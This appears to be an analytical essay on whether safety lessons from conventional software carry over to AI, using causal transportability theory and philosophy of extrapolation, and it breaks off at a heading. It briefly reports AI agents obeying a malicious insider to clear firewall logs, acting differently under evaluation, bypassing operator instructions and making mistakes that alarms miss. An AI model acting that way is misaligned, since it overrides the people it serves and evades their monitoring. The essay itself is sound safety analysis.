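# When Safety Lessons From Conventional Software Transfer to Advanced AI

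## What a safety lesson claims, and why AI may be a different setting

Software engineers have spent decades working out how to keep programs from doing harm. They test a program before releasing it, run duplicates in case one fails, patch faults after release, keep instructions apart from data, prove that critical code is correct, and write down the argument for believing that a system is safe. These are assurance practices, meaning activities meant to make a system safe or to give grounds for believing that it is. Most of them were developed for conventional software, whose behaviour follows from instructions that people can read and that people, or lately AI tools, have written. Large language models get most of their behaviour from numbers that a training process fits to data, so it is not obvious which of the older lessons still hold for them.

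### A fixed bug stays fixed

One familiar lesson is that a bug, once fixed, stays fixed. Suppose a shop's website should waive the delivery charge on orders of £50 or more, but charges for an order of exactly £50. A programmer finds the line that compares the total with 50 and changes "more than" to "at least". She also adds an automatic test that tries a £50 order on every later version, and the error does not come back.

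Behind this everyday story is a causal claim with four parts:

- The intervention: correct the faulty instruction and keep a test for it.
- The outcome: that failure stops, and does not recur in later versions.
- The setting: a program whose text the programmer can read and change.
- The mechanism: the computer does what the instructions state, so the failure goes when the faulty instruction goes, and the test catches anyone who puts it back.

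A safety lesson is a claim that a certain practice makes a system safer or more secure, by some amount and through some mechanism. Other assurance practices rest on the same kind of claim.

| Practice | Intervention | Outcome | Mechanism in conventional software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Run the program on chosen inputs and correct what fails | Fewer failures in use | The chosen inputs resemble real ones, and the program behaves in use as it did in the test |
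| Redundancy | Run several versions and compare results | One fault does less harm | Different versions seldom fail on the same input |
| Least privilege | Give each component only the permissions its task requires | A hijacked component does less damage | Code outside the component enforces the limit |
| Proof | Show mathematically that the code meets a precise statement of what it must do | No breach of that statement | The code fixes the behaviour |
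| Safety case | Set out the argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use | Fewer unsafe systems enter service | Reviewers find the gaps and act on them |

A safety case is meant to improve the decision about whether to release a system. A better decision counts as an outcome, even though writing the argument doesn't change the system itself.

A practice might work through any of several mechanisms, and it matters which. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, by NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway, raises this point about standards for safety-critical software, such as DO-178C for aircraft software. A standard might work because the reviews and tests it requires catch mistakes. It might also work because developers pick up good habits from reading it, because compliance is hard enough to keep incompetent firms out, or because certifiers can use it to insist on a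 safer design. Graydon and Holloway want to know why a standard works as well as whether it does, "lest seemingly innocuous changes in practice disrupt the mechanisms" that have been providing safety.

Replacing a hand-written component with a trained model can remove what made a safety standard work. DO-178C may work because developers trace each requirement to the code that meets it, and a trained model has no such code. It may instead work because certifiers can refuse approval, which would still help with a trained model as long as they can tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

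### Where behaviour comes from

A programmer writing conventional software decides what the computer should do, breaks the job into steps and writes them in a programming language. The computer carries them out. If the result is wrong, someone can search the code for the step responsible.

A learned system has no such text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes how developers make such a system. They start with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units, with a number called a weight for the strength of each connection between units. A training algorithm runs examples through the network and, where the output is wrong, adjusts the weights to improve it. Pre-training repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers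 train the model further on examples of the work they want, or reward outputs that people prefer or that a checker can confirm. They alternate this training with tests until the results satisfy them.

People write a language model's training algorithm, select the data and design the rewards, but nobody writes the weights that its answers depend on. So when the model gives wrong advice about delivery charges, there may be no line of code for a programmer to correct. The developers can train it further or change the text that accompanies each request, but either step may also alter its behaviour on many other requests. They have to find out by experiment whether the repair lasts.

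Users rarely use a model on its own, though. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Developers also build "scaffolding", code that lets a model plan, use tools and act on other systems. A model equipped in this way is an AI agent. The software around the model, including tools, permissions, logs and interfaces, is conventional code that a programmer can read and fix in the ordinary way.

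One product can therefore contain both conventional software and a learned system, and a single incident can involve both. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, includes such a scenario. An organisation gives an agent wide write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch on every machine and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider is not in the IT group that should be able to order this. An engineer can narrow the agent's permissions, and that repair will hold as well as any other repair to code. But it will not change the model's readiness to go along with the request, which comes from the weights. In the language of causal inference, conventional software is the source,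 the setting where people learned the lesson, and the learned system is the target, the setting where they would like to apply it.

### The case that software intuitions mislead

Five beliefs that serve people well with ordinary software go wrong when they apply them to language models.

1. Vulnerabilities come from mistakes in the code. In a model, bad behaviour mostly comes from the training data, and usually from the combined effect of a great deal of it. FineWeb, one popular dataset, runs to about 11 trillion words. A person reading without a break would need some 85,000 years to get through it.
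2. Careful reading will turn up the fault. Nobody can look at a misbehaving model and work out which documents caused the behaviour, so developers tend to add data, or filter it, and train again.
3. A bug, once fixed, does not come back. After retraining, developers know that the behaviour has gone for the prompts they tried. Some other wording may still bring it out.
4. The same program does the same thing every time. An extra question mark can change a model's answer, and most companies add some randomness on purpose.
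5. If a team agrees on a specification, it can build to it. Developers can train for narrow goals that they know how to test, such as writing code. They cannot guarantee that a model will never, under any prompt, help with a crime.

The list describes ordinary software too generously. Distributed systems, parallel code and programs closely tied to human procedures break several of these rules. The fourth belief is the weakest of the five, since plenty of conventional programs use random numbers or depend on timing, and a tester can remove much of a model's variation by fixing its random seed. The first three come down to a single point that is harder to answer, which is that nobody can find the cause of a learned system's behaviour in text that people can read. The mechanism behind the bug-fixing lesson depends on finding the cause that way.

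Manheim (2024) went further in *AI is Not Software* and argued that a model is not software at all. People use software to take and edit wedding photographs, but a photograph is not software, and nobody tests the camera's code because a photograph turned out badly. On this view, a model is likewise something that software produces and runs. Developers "grow" it from data, without a list of requested features. When it misbehaves, they seldom go back to the training data and training algorithm, which are the closest thing it has to source code.

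Critics replied that running a model is just executing code, with the weights as part of the program's data. A few weeks later, in *Technologies and Terminology*, Manheim gave up the literal claim and adopted a reader's comparison, that an AI system is software in roughly the way that a human being is chemistry. That description of a person is true but seldom helps predict what the person will do. Similarly, software is only a state of the hardware, yet someone who thought purely in terms of circuits would not have foreseen the profession of programmer. We should judge concepts by how well they help us predict behaviour, and "program" and "algorithm" help rather little with a trained model.

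This version is much stronger, but it does not quite support Manheim's last step, which is to reject the habit of seeing the model and the code around it as one software product. Doctors use chemistry when the problem is chemical. Similarly, the excessive permission in the firewall scenario was an ordinary software fault, and someone who had put software concepts aside might have missed it.

### The case that AI is one more engineered system

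Government security agencies emphasize what AI has in common with other software. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a post for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Lai and Spring write that "AI is a type of software system". They stress this because an attacker who wants to change a model's output can craft a deceptive input, but can also break into the server, which attackers already know how to do. Weaknesses specific to AI therefore matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. Lai and Spring concede that such weaknesses exist, since inputs that trick a model into misclassifying an image are, in practice, a different problem from ordinary input checking.

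The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies took the same position in 2026, calling AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" that organisations should handle within existing security frameworks. But some of the warnings in their guidance fit poorly with that description. Agents may behave differently during an evaluation, bypass their operators' instructions, or find shortcuts that defeat the purpose of a task. For now the agencies recommend agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work.

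The argument about attackers is useful for deciding what to repair first, but less useful when nobody is attacking and the model itself does something its developers did not intend.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, defends the older methods on different grounds. System safety is an engineering discipline that has dealt with hazards in software-based systems for decades. Its practitioners hold that safety belongs to a whole system, including the people who operate it and the rules they work under, so a model alone is neither safe nor unsafe. Safety also differs from reliability. Accurate facial recognition can do great harm when someone uses it to persecute a group, while aviation copes with wrong weather forecasts because pilots get real-time measurements and train for surprises. If that is right, an opaque component is no reason to abandon the discipline. However,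 Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that a model's design determines how it learns, not what it will learn.

Dobbe applies the discipline to general-purpose AI and concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that in many safety-critical settings a simpler system may be the sensible choice. A safety method can therefore transfer well to AI and still lead to the conclusion that a system should not be built.

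Some software engineers take a position between the two camps. Kang and Shaw (2024), in *tl;dr*, expected AI to make their field rethink what correctness means without making the field irrelevant. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, granted that the statistical basis of language models differs in kind from the uncertainty engineers already knew, such as variation in a sensor's readings. She still wants a single catalogue of assurance techniques that describes those for AI on the same terms as the rest.

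Arguing over whether AI "is software" settles very little, because the label is not enough to determine whether a given mechanism operates in a given part of a product. That has to be worked out separately for each lesson. One tool for this, from causal inference, is the selection diagram, which marks the mechanisms that may differ between two settings.

### Lessons that were never true

A safety lesson may fail in an AI system because it relied on a mechanism that conventional software has and the weights lack, or because it was never true of conventional software either. In the first case, engineers can look for a substitute mechanism or move the task into the surrounding software, where the old one still works. In the second, research on neural networks will not explain the failure, and critics who blame AI for it wrongly assume that the lesson used to hold.

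Even the lesson about fixing bugs needs to be qualified. Shaw retells the experience of an engineer whose software measures wafers in semiconductor factories. Other teams had noticed a bug in his component and compensated for it in their own programs. When he corrected the bug, it stayed fixed, but their programs then overcompensated, which made the surrounding system worse.

A stronger counterexample to the idea that validated code is safe to leave running came in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The company's initial analysis, in Shaw's paraphrase, was that it had validated the code in February and had since released only data. Conventional software's behaviour, like that of machine learning systems, can therefore depend on data rather than code. But engineers identified the flaw within hours,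 because a person can inspect a configuration file.

For many practices, nobody knows whether the lesson is true even in conventional software. Aviation software has an excellent safety record, and people often credit the standards for it. Graydon and Holloway argue that careful developers might be the reason for both the compliance and the safety, that nobody has properly measured the correlation, and that serious accidents are too rare in many applications to measure it well. They add that a standard might work less well for newer, more autonomous systems than for past ones. The evidence for individual techniques is little better. For example, experts disagree about the value of a demanding test-coverage criterion that aviation uses, and there is little public data to settle the matter. Graydon and Holloway were reporting on a 2014 workshop. More than a decade later, Shaw still finds that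 her field has no systematic understanding of the relative merits of its methods.

If engineers never measured how much a practice helped conventional software, they cannot calculate how much of that benefit carries over to a learned system. They can still ask whether the practice's mechanism could operate there at all.

Seven lessons can be examined both for whether they hold in conventional software and for whether they transfer to AI. Four concern reusing components with a good record, testing before release, relying on several versions or layers, and separating instructions from data while limiting permissions. The other three concern finding, fixing and publicising faults; proving that a system meets its specification; and analysing hazards and arguing in writing that a system is safe.

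## The formal conditions for carrying a causal finding to a new setting

Researchers who run a medical trial in one city usually want to use the result in other cities, where they can collect records but cannot experiment. A causal finding's external validity is how far it holds outside the original setting. Textbooks long treated external validity as a list of "threats", meaning things that might go wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, instead worked out which assumptions would justify applying a finding in a new setting. They suspected that researchers prefer to list threats because it looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism.

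Their examples concern patients, but the same mathematics applies to software projects. It specifies fairly precisely what must stay the same between conventional software and a learned system for a safety lesson to carry over.

### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. The graph is based on a structural causal model, which has a function for each variable. The function computes the variable's value from its direct causes and from background factors outside the model. Each function represents one mechanism.

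Take code review, in which a second programmer reads a change to a program before it goes into the product. A small graph might have three variables:

- X: whether the change goes through review.
- Z: whether the change is small or large.
- Y: whether a fault in the change escapes to users.

An arrow runs from X to Y because reviewers catch faults. Another runs from Z to Y because large changes contain more faults. A third runs from Z to X because programmers are more likely to ask for review of large changes. Leaving out an arrow is also a claim. If the graph has no arrow from the day of the week to Y, its author is claiming that the day makes no difference to Y when Y's direct causes are held fixed.

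In this team, reviewed changes may well have more escaped faults than unreviewed ones because they are larger. The conditional probability `P(y|x)`, the share of cases with outcome y among those where X happens to equal x, therefore mixes the effect of review with the effect of size. The do-operator separates them. To find `P(y|do(x))`, we delete the function that normally sets X, fix X at x in every case, and leave all the other functions alone. A randomised experiment does the same thing physically, since a coin toss decides which changes are reviewed, regardless of their size.

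Sometimes an analyst can work out `P(y|do(x))` without an experiment. Here, comparing reviewed and unreviewed changes of the same size would be enough. But if X and Y also share an unmeasured cause (a hidden confounder), the analyst often cannot work it out from records alone.

### Los Angeles and New York

Pearl and Bareinboim introduce the problem with a randomised trial in Los Angeles, which measures the effect of a treatment X on an outcome Y in every age group Z. Nobody can run a trial in New York, but records show that New Yorkers are older on average. The aim is to find the effect of X on Y in New York, written `P*(y|do(x))`, where the asterisk marks a New York quantity.

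If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, one can take the age-specific results from Los Angeles and average them using New York's ages:

`P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)`

The symbol `Σ_z` means the sum of the products for all age groups. This calculation is the transport formula in its simplest form. Demographers have used it for more than a century and call it standardisation, usually without asking why the age-specific effects should be the same in both places.

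Now suppose that nobody recorded age, and that Z is proficiency in the language instead. Proficiency goes along with age but has no effect on the treatment or the outcome. New York's scores differ from those in Los Angeles. If the two cities have the same mix of ages, and New Yorkers just learn the language younger, the difference in scores is irrelevant and the Los Angeles result holds as it stands:

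`P*(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(x))`

Reweighting by language score would introduce an error here, because age shapes how people respond, and a New Yorker with a given score is probably of a different age from someone in Los Angeles with the same score. But the scores might instead differ because New Yorkers are older, in which case the unadjusted result may be wrong. The records of language, treatment and outcome can be identical under both explanations, so an analyst has to know something about how people in the two cities acquire their language skills.

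In the last example Z is a biological marker, such as cholesterol level, that lies between the treatment and the disease. The treatment changes the marker, and the marker affects the disease. New Yorkers differ in how strongly their marker responds to the treatment. Provided that no hidden factor affects both the treatment and the marker, the right formula is:

`P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z|x)`

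The weights are now the shares of New Yorkers at each marker level among those who received treatment x. The overall shares, `P*(z)`, would be wrong because the treatment changes people's marker levels.

*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012), a lecture, had already presented these formulas together. They all use the same kinds of data on X, Y and Z, so a statistician could not choose between them from the data alone. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is "a causal, not statistical notion". Pearl similarly criticized meta-analysis, the usual method for pooling studies, as "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas".

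### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim mark possible differences between two settings by adding S-nodes to the causal graph, which is then called a selection diagram. An S-node points into a variable if the function that sets the variable, or the background factors that feed into it, might differ between source and target. The age example has a single S-node, which points into age (Z), because whatever draws older people to New York affects only the mix of ages.

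Leaving out an S-node is a stronger claim than including one, because it means that the variable's mechanism works identically in both settings. Putting an S-node on every variable would be cautious, but the two settings would then have no mechanism in common, and nobody could learn anything about one from experiments in the other.

An effect is transportable if, for any functions that fit the diagram, one can compute it uniquely from source experiments, source observations and target observations. At one extreme, which Pearl and Bareinboim call direct transportability, the effect is the same in both settings and one can copy the number, as in the benign version of the language example. At the other extreme, trivial transportability, target observations are enough by themselves to compute the effect.

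Most useful cases lie in between, and they depend on finding an S-admissible set. This is a set of measured variables that makes the outcome independent of the S-nodes once those variables and the treatment are held fixed. If someone already knows these variables and the treatment, learning which city a patient comes from does not help predict the outcome. To check a set on the diagram, one removes all arrows into X, because an experimenter now controls it, and then confirms that the set blocks every path from an S-node to Y.

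Age is S-admissible in the first example, and the transport formula follows in three steps.

1. Write the effect in New York as an average over age groups: `Σ_z P*(y|do(x), z) P*(z|do(x))`. This is true by the ordinary rules of probability.
2. Replace `P*(y|do(x), z)` with `P(y|do(x), z)`, the result from Los Angeles. S-admissibility is what permits this.
3. Replace `P*(z|do(x))` with `P*(z)`, because no treatment changes a patient's age.

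Every term left in the formula is something that a researcher can measure, either in the Los Angeles trial or in New York's records.

### Code review at two companies

In an invented example, Company A randomly assigns some code changes to review and counts how many changes let a fault reach users. Review lowers the rate from 5% to 2% for small changes and from 20% to 10% for large ones. At Company A, 80% of changes are small. Company B has never run such an experiment, but its records show that only 30% of its changes are small.

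| | Faults escape without review | Faults escape with review |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes | 5% | 2% |
| Large changes | 20% | 10% |
| All changes at A (80% small) | 8.0% | 3.6% |
| All changes at B (30% small) | 15.5% | 7.6% |

The last row comes from the transport formula. With review, for instance, B should expect 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.6%.

Less careful ways of using A's result produce errors of different sizes. A manager at B who copies the figure of 3.6% will see more than twice as many escaped faults as she planned for. If she instead subtracts the 4.4 percentage points by which review lowered A's figure from her own 15.5%, she gets 11.1% and underestimates the benefit of review. She comes closest by assuming that review removes the same proportion of faults as it did at A, 55%, which gives about 7.0%. But this works only because review happens to remove similar proportions of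 faults from small and large changes, 60% and 50%.

So far the companies differ only in their mix of changes. Other differences put the S-node in other places.

| What differs at B | S-node points into | What the manager should do |
|---|---|---|
| How teams choose which changes to review | X | Ignore it |
| The mix of small and large changes | Z | Reweight by B's mix |
| How often faults escape from changes of the same size with the same review | Y | Collect data at B |

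The manager can ignore a difference in how teams choose changes because A's experiment had already overridden A's usual way of choosing them. This holds only if "review" means the same activity at both companies. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) mentions work on "compound treatments", which people can carry out in several ways, such as exercising for at least 15 minutes a day. If a programmer reads the changes at A and a language model reads them at B, "review" refers to a different treatment at each company, and the difference shouldn't be marked on X.

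An S-node that points into Y is much harder to deal with. Suppose that B writes its programs in a language that its reviewers barely know. Holding the size of a change fixed does not help, and neither does holding any other variable in the graph fixed, because the S-node's arrow leads directly to the outcome. If researchers work out that the reviewers' knowledge of the language explains the difference, and A's experiment included some reviewers who knew equally little, they can add this knowledge to the graph as another covariate for reweighting. As long as the source of the difference remains unknown, only data from B can help.

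How much data B needs depends on whether there is a hidden confounder. Without one, B can compare its own reviewed and unreviewed changes of the same size, and A's experiment adds nothing. But if programmers at B ask for review when they feel unsure of their work, and nobody records this, even complete records from B combined with A's experiment may not be enough.

Bareinboim and Pearl prove this with a pair of toy models. In both, U is a hidden coin toss with values 0 and 1, and X equals U unless an experimenter sets it. In the source, both models set Y to 1 exactly when X and U differ, so no experiment there could tell the models apart. In the target, one model sets Y to 1 whenever X and U agree, and the other always sets Y to 1. Without intervention, X and U always agree, so observers of the target would see Y equal 1 every time under either model. If an experimenter forces X to be 1,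 X and U agree only half the time, so Y equals 1 in half of all cases under the first model and in all cases under the second. Because experiments in the source and observations of the target fit both models equally well, finding the effect of X on Y in the target would require an experiment there.

Data from the target can also be hard to get. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025), a paper on prediction across settings, gives the error in terms of n, the number of cases from the target. Each mechanism that does not carry over adds an error proportional to 1/n. If all the mechanisms are new, the error depends on n alone, and a large amount of source data does not help.

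### When exact transport is impossible

Bareinboim and Pearl give an algorithm for deciding whether an effect is transportable, which is hard to tell by inspection in larger graphs. The algorithm breaks the effect into factors and checks whether each one can be taken directly from the source experiments or computed from target observations. If any factor cannot be obtained in either way, the algorithm stops and reports failure.

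They also proved that the algorithm is complete, so it finds a formula whenever one exists. The algorithm fails, and the effect is not transportable, exactly when the diagram contains a structure they call an s-hedge. Roughly, this is a cluster of variables linked by hidden common causes. The cluster includes the treatment and variables leading to the outcome, and an S-node points into it, though not necessarily at the outcome itself. After a failure, a cleverer analysis of the same data will not help. One needs new data or a further assumption, such as that separate causes simply add up.

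Even when an effect is not transportable, it may still be possible to bound it. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) defines an effect as partially transportable if the data and diagram confine it to a range that is narrower than 0 to 1 and valid for every model that fits them. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) obtains such ranges by splitting the effect into factors and bounding only the missing ones.

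The invented companies illustrate how much the usefulness of such a range can vary. Suppose B knows that review works as it does at A for small changes, but doesn't know how well it works for large ones. The rate of escaped faults in reviewed large changes could be anything from 0% to 100%. Since large changes make up 70% of the total, the overall rate lies between 0.6% and 70.6%, a range that is correct but too wide to be much use. If large changes made up only 5%, the range would be 1.9% to 6.9%, which is narrow enough for a manager to plan around.

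Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, apply the approach to the worst error that a trained classifier might make in a new setting. In one of their constructed examples, a classifier errs in 1% of cases in one source, 4% in another and 49% in the target, which is about as good as guessing. It relies on a variable that is almost free of noise in both sources but pure noise in the target. A cruder classifier that uses only the direct causes of the outcome errs in 20% of cases in all three settings. Nobody could tell from the source error rates that the cruder classifier is the safer choice. More source data would not help, because the uncertainty is about which of several possible targets the classifier will be used in.

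Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, go further by replacing the yes-or-no verdict with an interval in every case, even without data from the target. The user declares which mechanisms may have shifted and sets a limit, called the "radius", on how much. The method then computes an interval that contains the true effect for every target within that radius.

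The result therefore depends heavily on the radius, and a test on real data showed how easy it is to choose the wrong one. Felekis and colleagues estimated how tree cover affects dissolved oxygen in the streams of Portland, Oregon, treating one stream, Fanno Creek, as the target and the other watersheds as the source. On their scale, conditions at the creek differed from the source by 1.165. But when they chose the radius that best fitted ordinary observations from the creek, they got 0.2, the smallest value they tried. The method produces a broad and a narrow interval. At a radius of 0.2, the narrow interval missed the correct value for all four levels of tree cover, and it covered all four only once the radius reached 2. The broad interval contained the correct values at 0.2, but at 0.5 it was already too wide to be informative.

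The method also works only for linear models and assumes that the graph and the source model are correct. For the streams, someone could measure the shift afterwards, but it is hard to say what would justify a declared limit on how far a safety practice's mechanism shifts between a hand-written program and a language model.

### Using the theory on software

In *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*, Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026) knew of no study in their field that had adopted these methods, and they note that even medical researchers rarely use them. They propose that software engineering researchers adopt them to address a long-standing problem: many programming experiments use students because professionals are expensive to recruit.

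The running example asks whether generative AI helps people find defects during code review. Less experienced reviewers probably benefit more, and they are also more likely to take part in the experiment, so the average result will overstate the benefit for working programmers as a whole. To correct for this, researchers can measure participants' experience, find out how experience is distributed among working programmers, and reweight the results to match.

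Frattini and colleagues tried this on simulated data. In each of 50 runs, about 175 of 1,000 subjects entered the experiment, and most of those were inexperienced. The true average effect was 16.7. A plain comparison of the two groups overestimated it badly, and a standard regression that assumed experience had a linear effect still overestimated it. Two transport methods recovered the true effect on average, but the one that reweighted individual subjects was much less stable than the one that predicted results for the whole population.

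They list seven preconditions, taken from a review of statistical methods for combining randomised trials with observational studies:

- The outcome on record for each subject is the one that the assigned treatment produces.
- The experimenter assigns treatment at random.
- Taking part in the experiment does not affect the outcome, once the relevant covariates are fixed.
- People with the same covariates have the same average outcome inside and outside the experiment.
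- The size of the effect does not depend on who takes part, given the covariates.
- At every level of the covariates, the average effect is the same in the experiment and in the target population.
- Everyone in the target population has some chance of being in the experiment.

The four middle conditions are closely related, and all require the measured covariates to account for every relevant difference, as S-admissibility does. The last condition is easy to overlook, but if a study includes no programmers with 30 years of experience, reweighting its results can't show how AI affects such programmers. Frattini and colleagues conclude that a team with plenty of students should spend its remaining effort on recruiting a few senior engineers.

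The discussion so far concerns transferring findings from one group of programmers to another. Transferring a lesson from conventional software to learned systems is more ambitious and usually starts with less evidence. The formula needs an experimental result from the source, broken down by covariates, and most assurance practices have no such result. An engineer can still use the diagram to draw the variables through which a practice works and mark the mechanisms that might differ between the two settings.

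That requires knowing where the S-nodes belong. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that this knowledge is harder to obtain than the knowledge behind an ordinary causal graph, but they regard it as a prerequisite for any justified transfer. *Transportability without Graphs* (Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou, 2025) presents an algorithm that needs no graph. The goal is to find covariates that are S-admissible and also remove confounding in the target. For such covariates, the experimental results in the source should match the observational data in the target, so `P(y|do(x), z)` should equal `P*(y|x, z)`. The algorithm therefore searches for covariates that make the two match.

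The algorithm sometimes makes a prediction when it should not. In one simulation, Lelova and colleagues hid the two variables that differed between the populations, so the algorithm should have made no prediction. It made none in 2 of 20 runs with 300 experimental cases, 9 of 20 with 1,000, and only 5 of 20 with 2,000, although its predictions in the remaining runs were about as accurate as those of the best alternative. The method also needs records from the target setting that already include the treatment and the outcome. Such records do not exist if people have never tried a practice on learned systems, and if they have tried it often, they may not need the lesson from conventional software. Philosophers call this problem the extrapolator's circle.

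### Variables with no counterpart

The most important limit for AI is that Pearl and Bareinboim define a selection diagram for two models "sharing a causal diagram". The models' functions may differ to any degree, but each variable must exist in both settings and have the same direct causes.

They relax this assumption slightly in a footnote. An investigator can start from the target's graph and mark the differences there, unless cause and effect are reversed between the settings or the source has all the target's arrows plus others. Those cases need a richer kind of diagram, which they leave aside. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016) suggests merging the two graphs by including every node and arrow from each, but still requires an investigator to end up with one graph valid for both populations. The later work also keeps this requirement,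 although Lelova and colleagues relax it in a supplement, provided that both of their data sets measure the same variables. Felekis and colleagues assume the same variables, graph and interventions throughout.

It helps to separate two ways a learned system can differ from conventional software. In the milder one, a variable exists in both settings but a different mechanism determines its value. For example, users may send a chatbot a different mix of requests from the one its testers tried, or a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. An S-node can represent either difference, and the diagram then shows whether reweighting is enough or whether someone has to collect new data.

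The problem is more serious when a variable in the source has no counterpart in the target. The lesson that a fixed bug stays fixed depends on the variable "the faulty line of code is present". A language model's weights contain no such line, so nobody can carry out the intervention, and `P*(y|do(x))` is undefined. Even the technical term "not transportable" does not apply, because it presupposes an effect in the target that the data fail to determine.

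Adding the missing variable to the model's graph with the value "none" would complete the merged graph, but it would not justify the comparison. Every source experiment on bug fixing had a line to fix, so no experiment measured what happens when the value is "none". The same problem arose for the programmers with 30 years of experience, except that here the unrepresented group is the entire target.

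Describing both settings in more general terms lets them share a graph. People can "repair the system" whether it is a program or a model, and "the failure comes back" is a possible outcome for both. However, the repair is an edit to a line of code in one setting and a further round of training in the other. These affect the failure in quite different ways, so an S-node has to point into the outcome, which is the one position where adjusting for covariates can't help. The general wording has therefore replaced a missing counterpart with a changed mechanism. It does make the question answerable, since researchers can retrain models and count how often a failure comes back. But the evidence has to come from learned systems, and experience with conventional software contributes little beyond the idea of checking whether failures return after a repair.

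A richer theory of how to match variables may eventually do better. Felekis and colleagues build on causal abstraction, which relates models that describe a system at different levels of detail and lets several variables in one model correspond to a single variable in another. They use only the special case in which the variables are identical. Nobody has yet shown how to match parts of a program with anything in a trained network well enough to transfer a safety finding from one to the other.

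The variables in the surrounding software do have counterparts in conventional software. An AI agent can have or lack permission to alter the firewall logs, just as a hand-written script can, and the same operating system enforces the rule for both. An engineer therefore has good reason to leave the S-node off the mechanism that blocks a forbidden write. There is still good reason to put one on whatever determines which writes the agent attempts.

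## What philosophers dispute about extrapolation

Drawing a selection diagram requires knowing which mechanisms differ between the two settings. Philosophers of science disagree about how anyone could find this out, and some think that carrying findings over from one setting is the wrong way to learn about the other.

The term "external validity" goes back to the psychologist Donald Campbell, who in 1957 distinguished it from internal validity. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in a particular experiment, while external validity concerns the populations, settings and variables to which the effect extends. Campbell and Julian Stanley kept the distinction in 1963 and made explicit that an effect might also depend on the exact treatment and on how researchers measure the outcome. Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, notes that this way of talking implies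 that researchers first establish a finding in one place and then ask how far it extends.

Staged release is a useful test case for the arguments. A company that updates an app often sends the new version to 1% of its users first, watches for crashes, and goes back to the old version if crashes increase, so most users never encounter the fault. If the company introduces a new language model in its customer-service chatbot the same way, can it expect the same protection?

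### The extrapolator's circle

One approach is to assume that a lesson transfers until someone gives a reason for doubt. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), calls this simple induction. It sometimes works. Reiss remarks that we can safely assume parachutes work for groups of people who have never tried them, because the effect is so large that differences in bone strength hardly matter. But Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, points out that simple induction lets people who know the least extrapolate most freely, since they are aware of the fewest differences. This makes it a poor rule for language models, whose weights nobody can interpret.

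The natural alternative is to check that the same mechanism operates in both settings. Steel's main example shows why this is difficult. Aflatoxins, poisons from mould, cause liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to aflatoxin also get more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease (Khosrowi 2019, *Extrapolation of causal effects*). Feeding people aflatoxin in a trial would be unethical, so researchers wanted to know whether humans were more like rats or mice. Tracing the whole path from aflatoxin to cancer in humans would have answered the question, but it would also have made the animal studies unnecessary.

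Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. People extrapolate because they cannot learn enough about the target directly, but justifying the extrapolation seems to require the knowledge they lack. To escape the circle, a method has to work with partial knowledge of the target that would not be enough to establish the effect on its own.

### Comparing only the stages that matter

Steel's remedy, comparative process tracing, has four steps:

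1. Work out the mechanism in the source, stage by stage. In rats, the body processes aflatoxin in two phases. If the second phase fails to neutralise the product, the product binds to DNA and causes mutations.
2. Identify the stages where source and target are likely to differ in ways that matter. Metabolism is an obvious candidate, since species process poisons differently.
3. Find a stage downstream of those differences through which any effect has to pass.
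4. Compare source and target there. If they are alike, any differences further upstream did not stop the effect from getting through, and nobody has to examine each earlier stage.

The first phase was similar in all three species, and even faster in mice. In the second phase, mice neutralised the poison extremely well, while rats and humans did not. Researchers also found the same kind of mutation in living rats and in human cells in a dish. They concluded that the rat was the better guide. The human cells had more of the damaging compounds bound to their DNA than the rats did, so the danger to people may be greater than the rat results suggest. Trott notes, however, that a sceptic would want to see rat cells in a dish as well.

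In a staged release, failures among the first users set off an alarm, and the company reverses the release before more people are harmed. The app and the chatbot probably differ most at the alarm. An app that crashes can send an error report, but a chatbot that invents a refund policy produces a fluent sentence and no error. Before releasing anything, the company can test the alarm by inserting wrong answers into a few hundred old conversations and counting how many it catches. If it misses most of them, the lesson does not carry over without changes.

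Good results would be less conclusive, because engineers can only insert the kinds of wrong answer they have thought of. The shortcut also works only if the alarm is a true bottleneck, and it may not be. Customers might complain enough that the company withdraws the model even though the alarm never went off.

Steel adds that an intervention can change the mechanism it relies on. He cites a Malaysian village where a government irrigation project let farmers grow two rice crops a year. At first, both landowners and poor labourers gained. But two crops meant harvesting quickly, so landowners began renting machines. Labourers then earned less in wages, and landowners cut back on the feasts and bonuses that had once secured the labourers' loyalty. The chatbot company could cause a similar change if it trained later models to set off fewer alarms. A model can set off fewer alarms by making fewer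 mistakes, or by making mistakes that the alarm doesn't detect.

### Supporting factors

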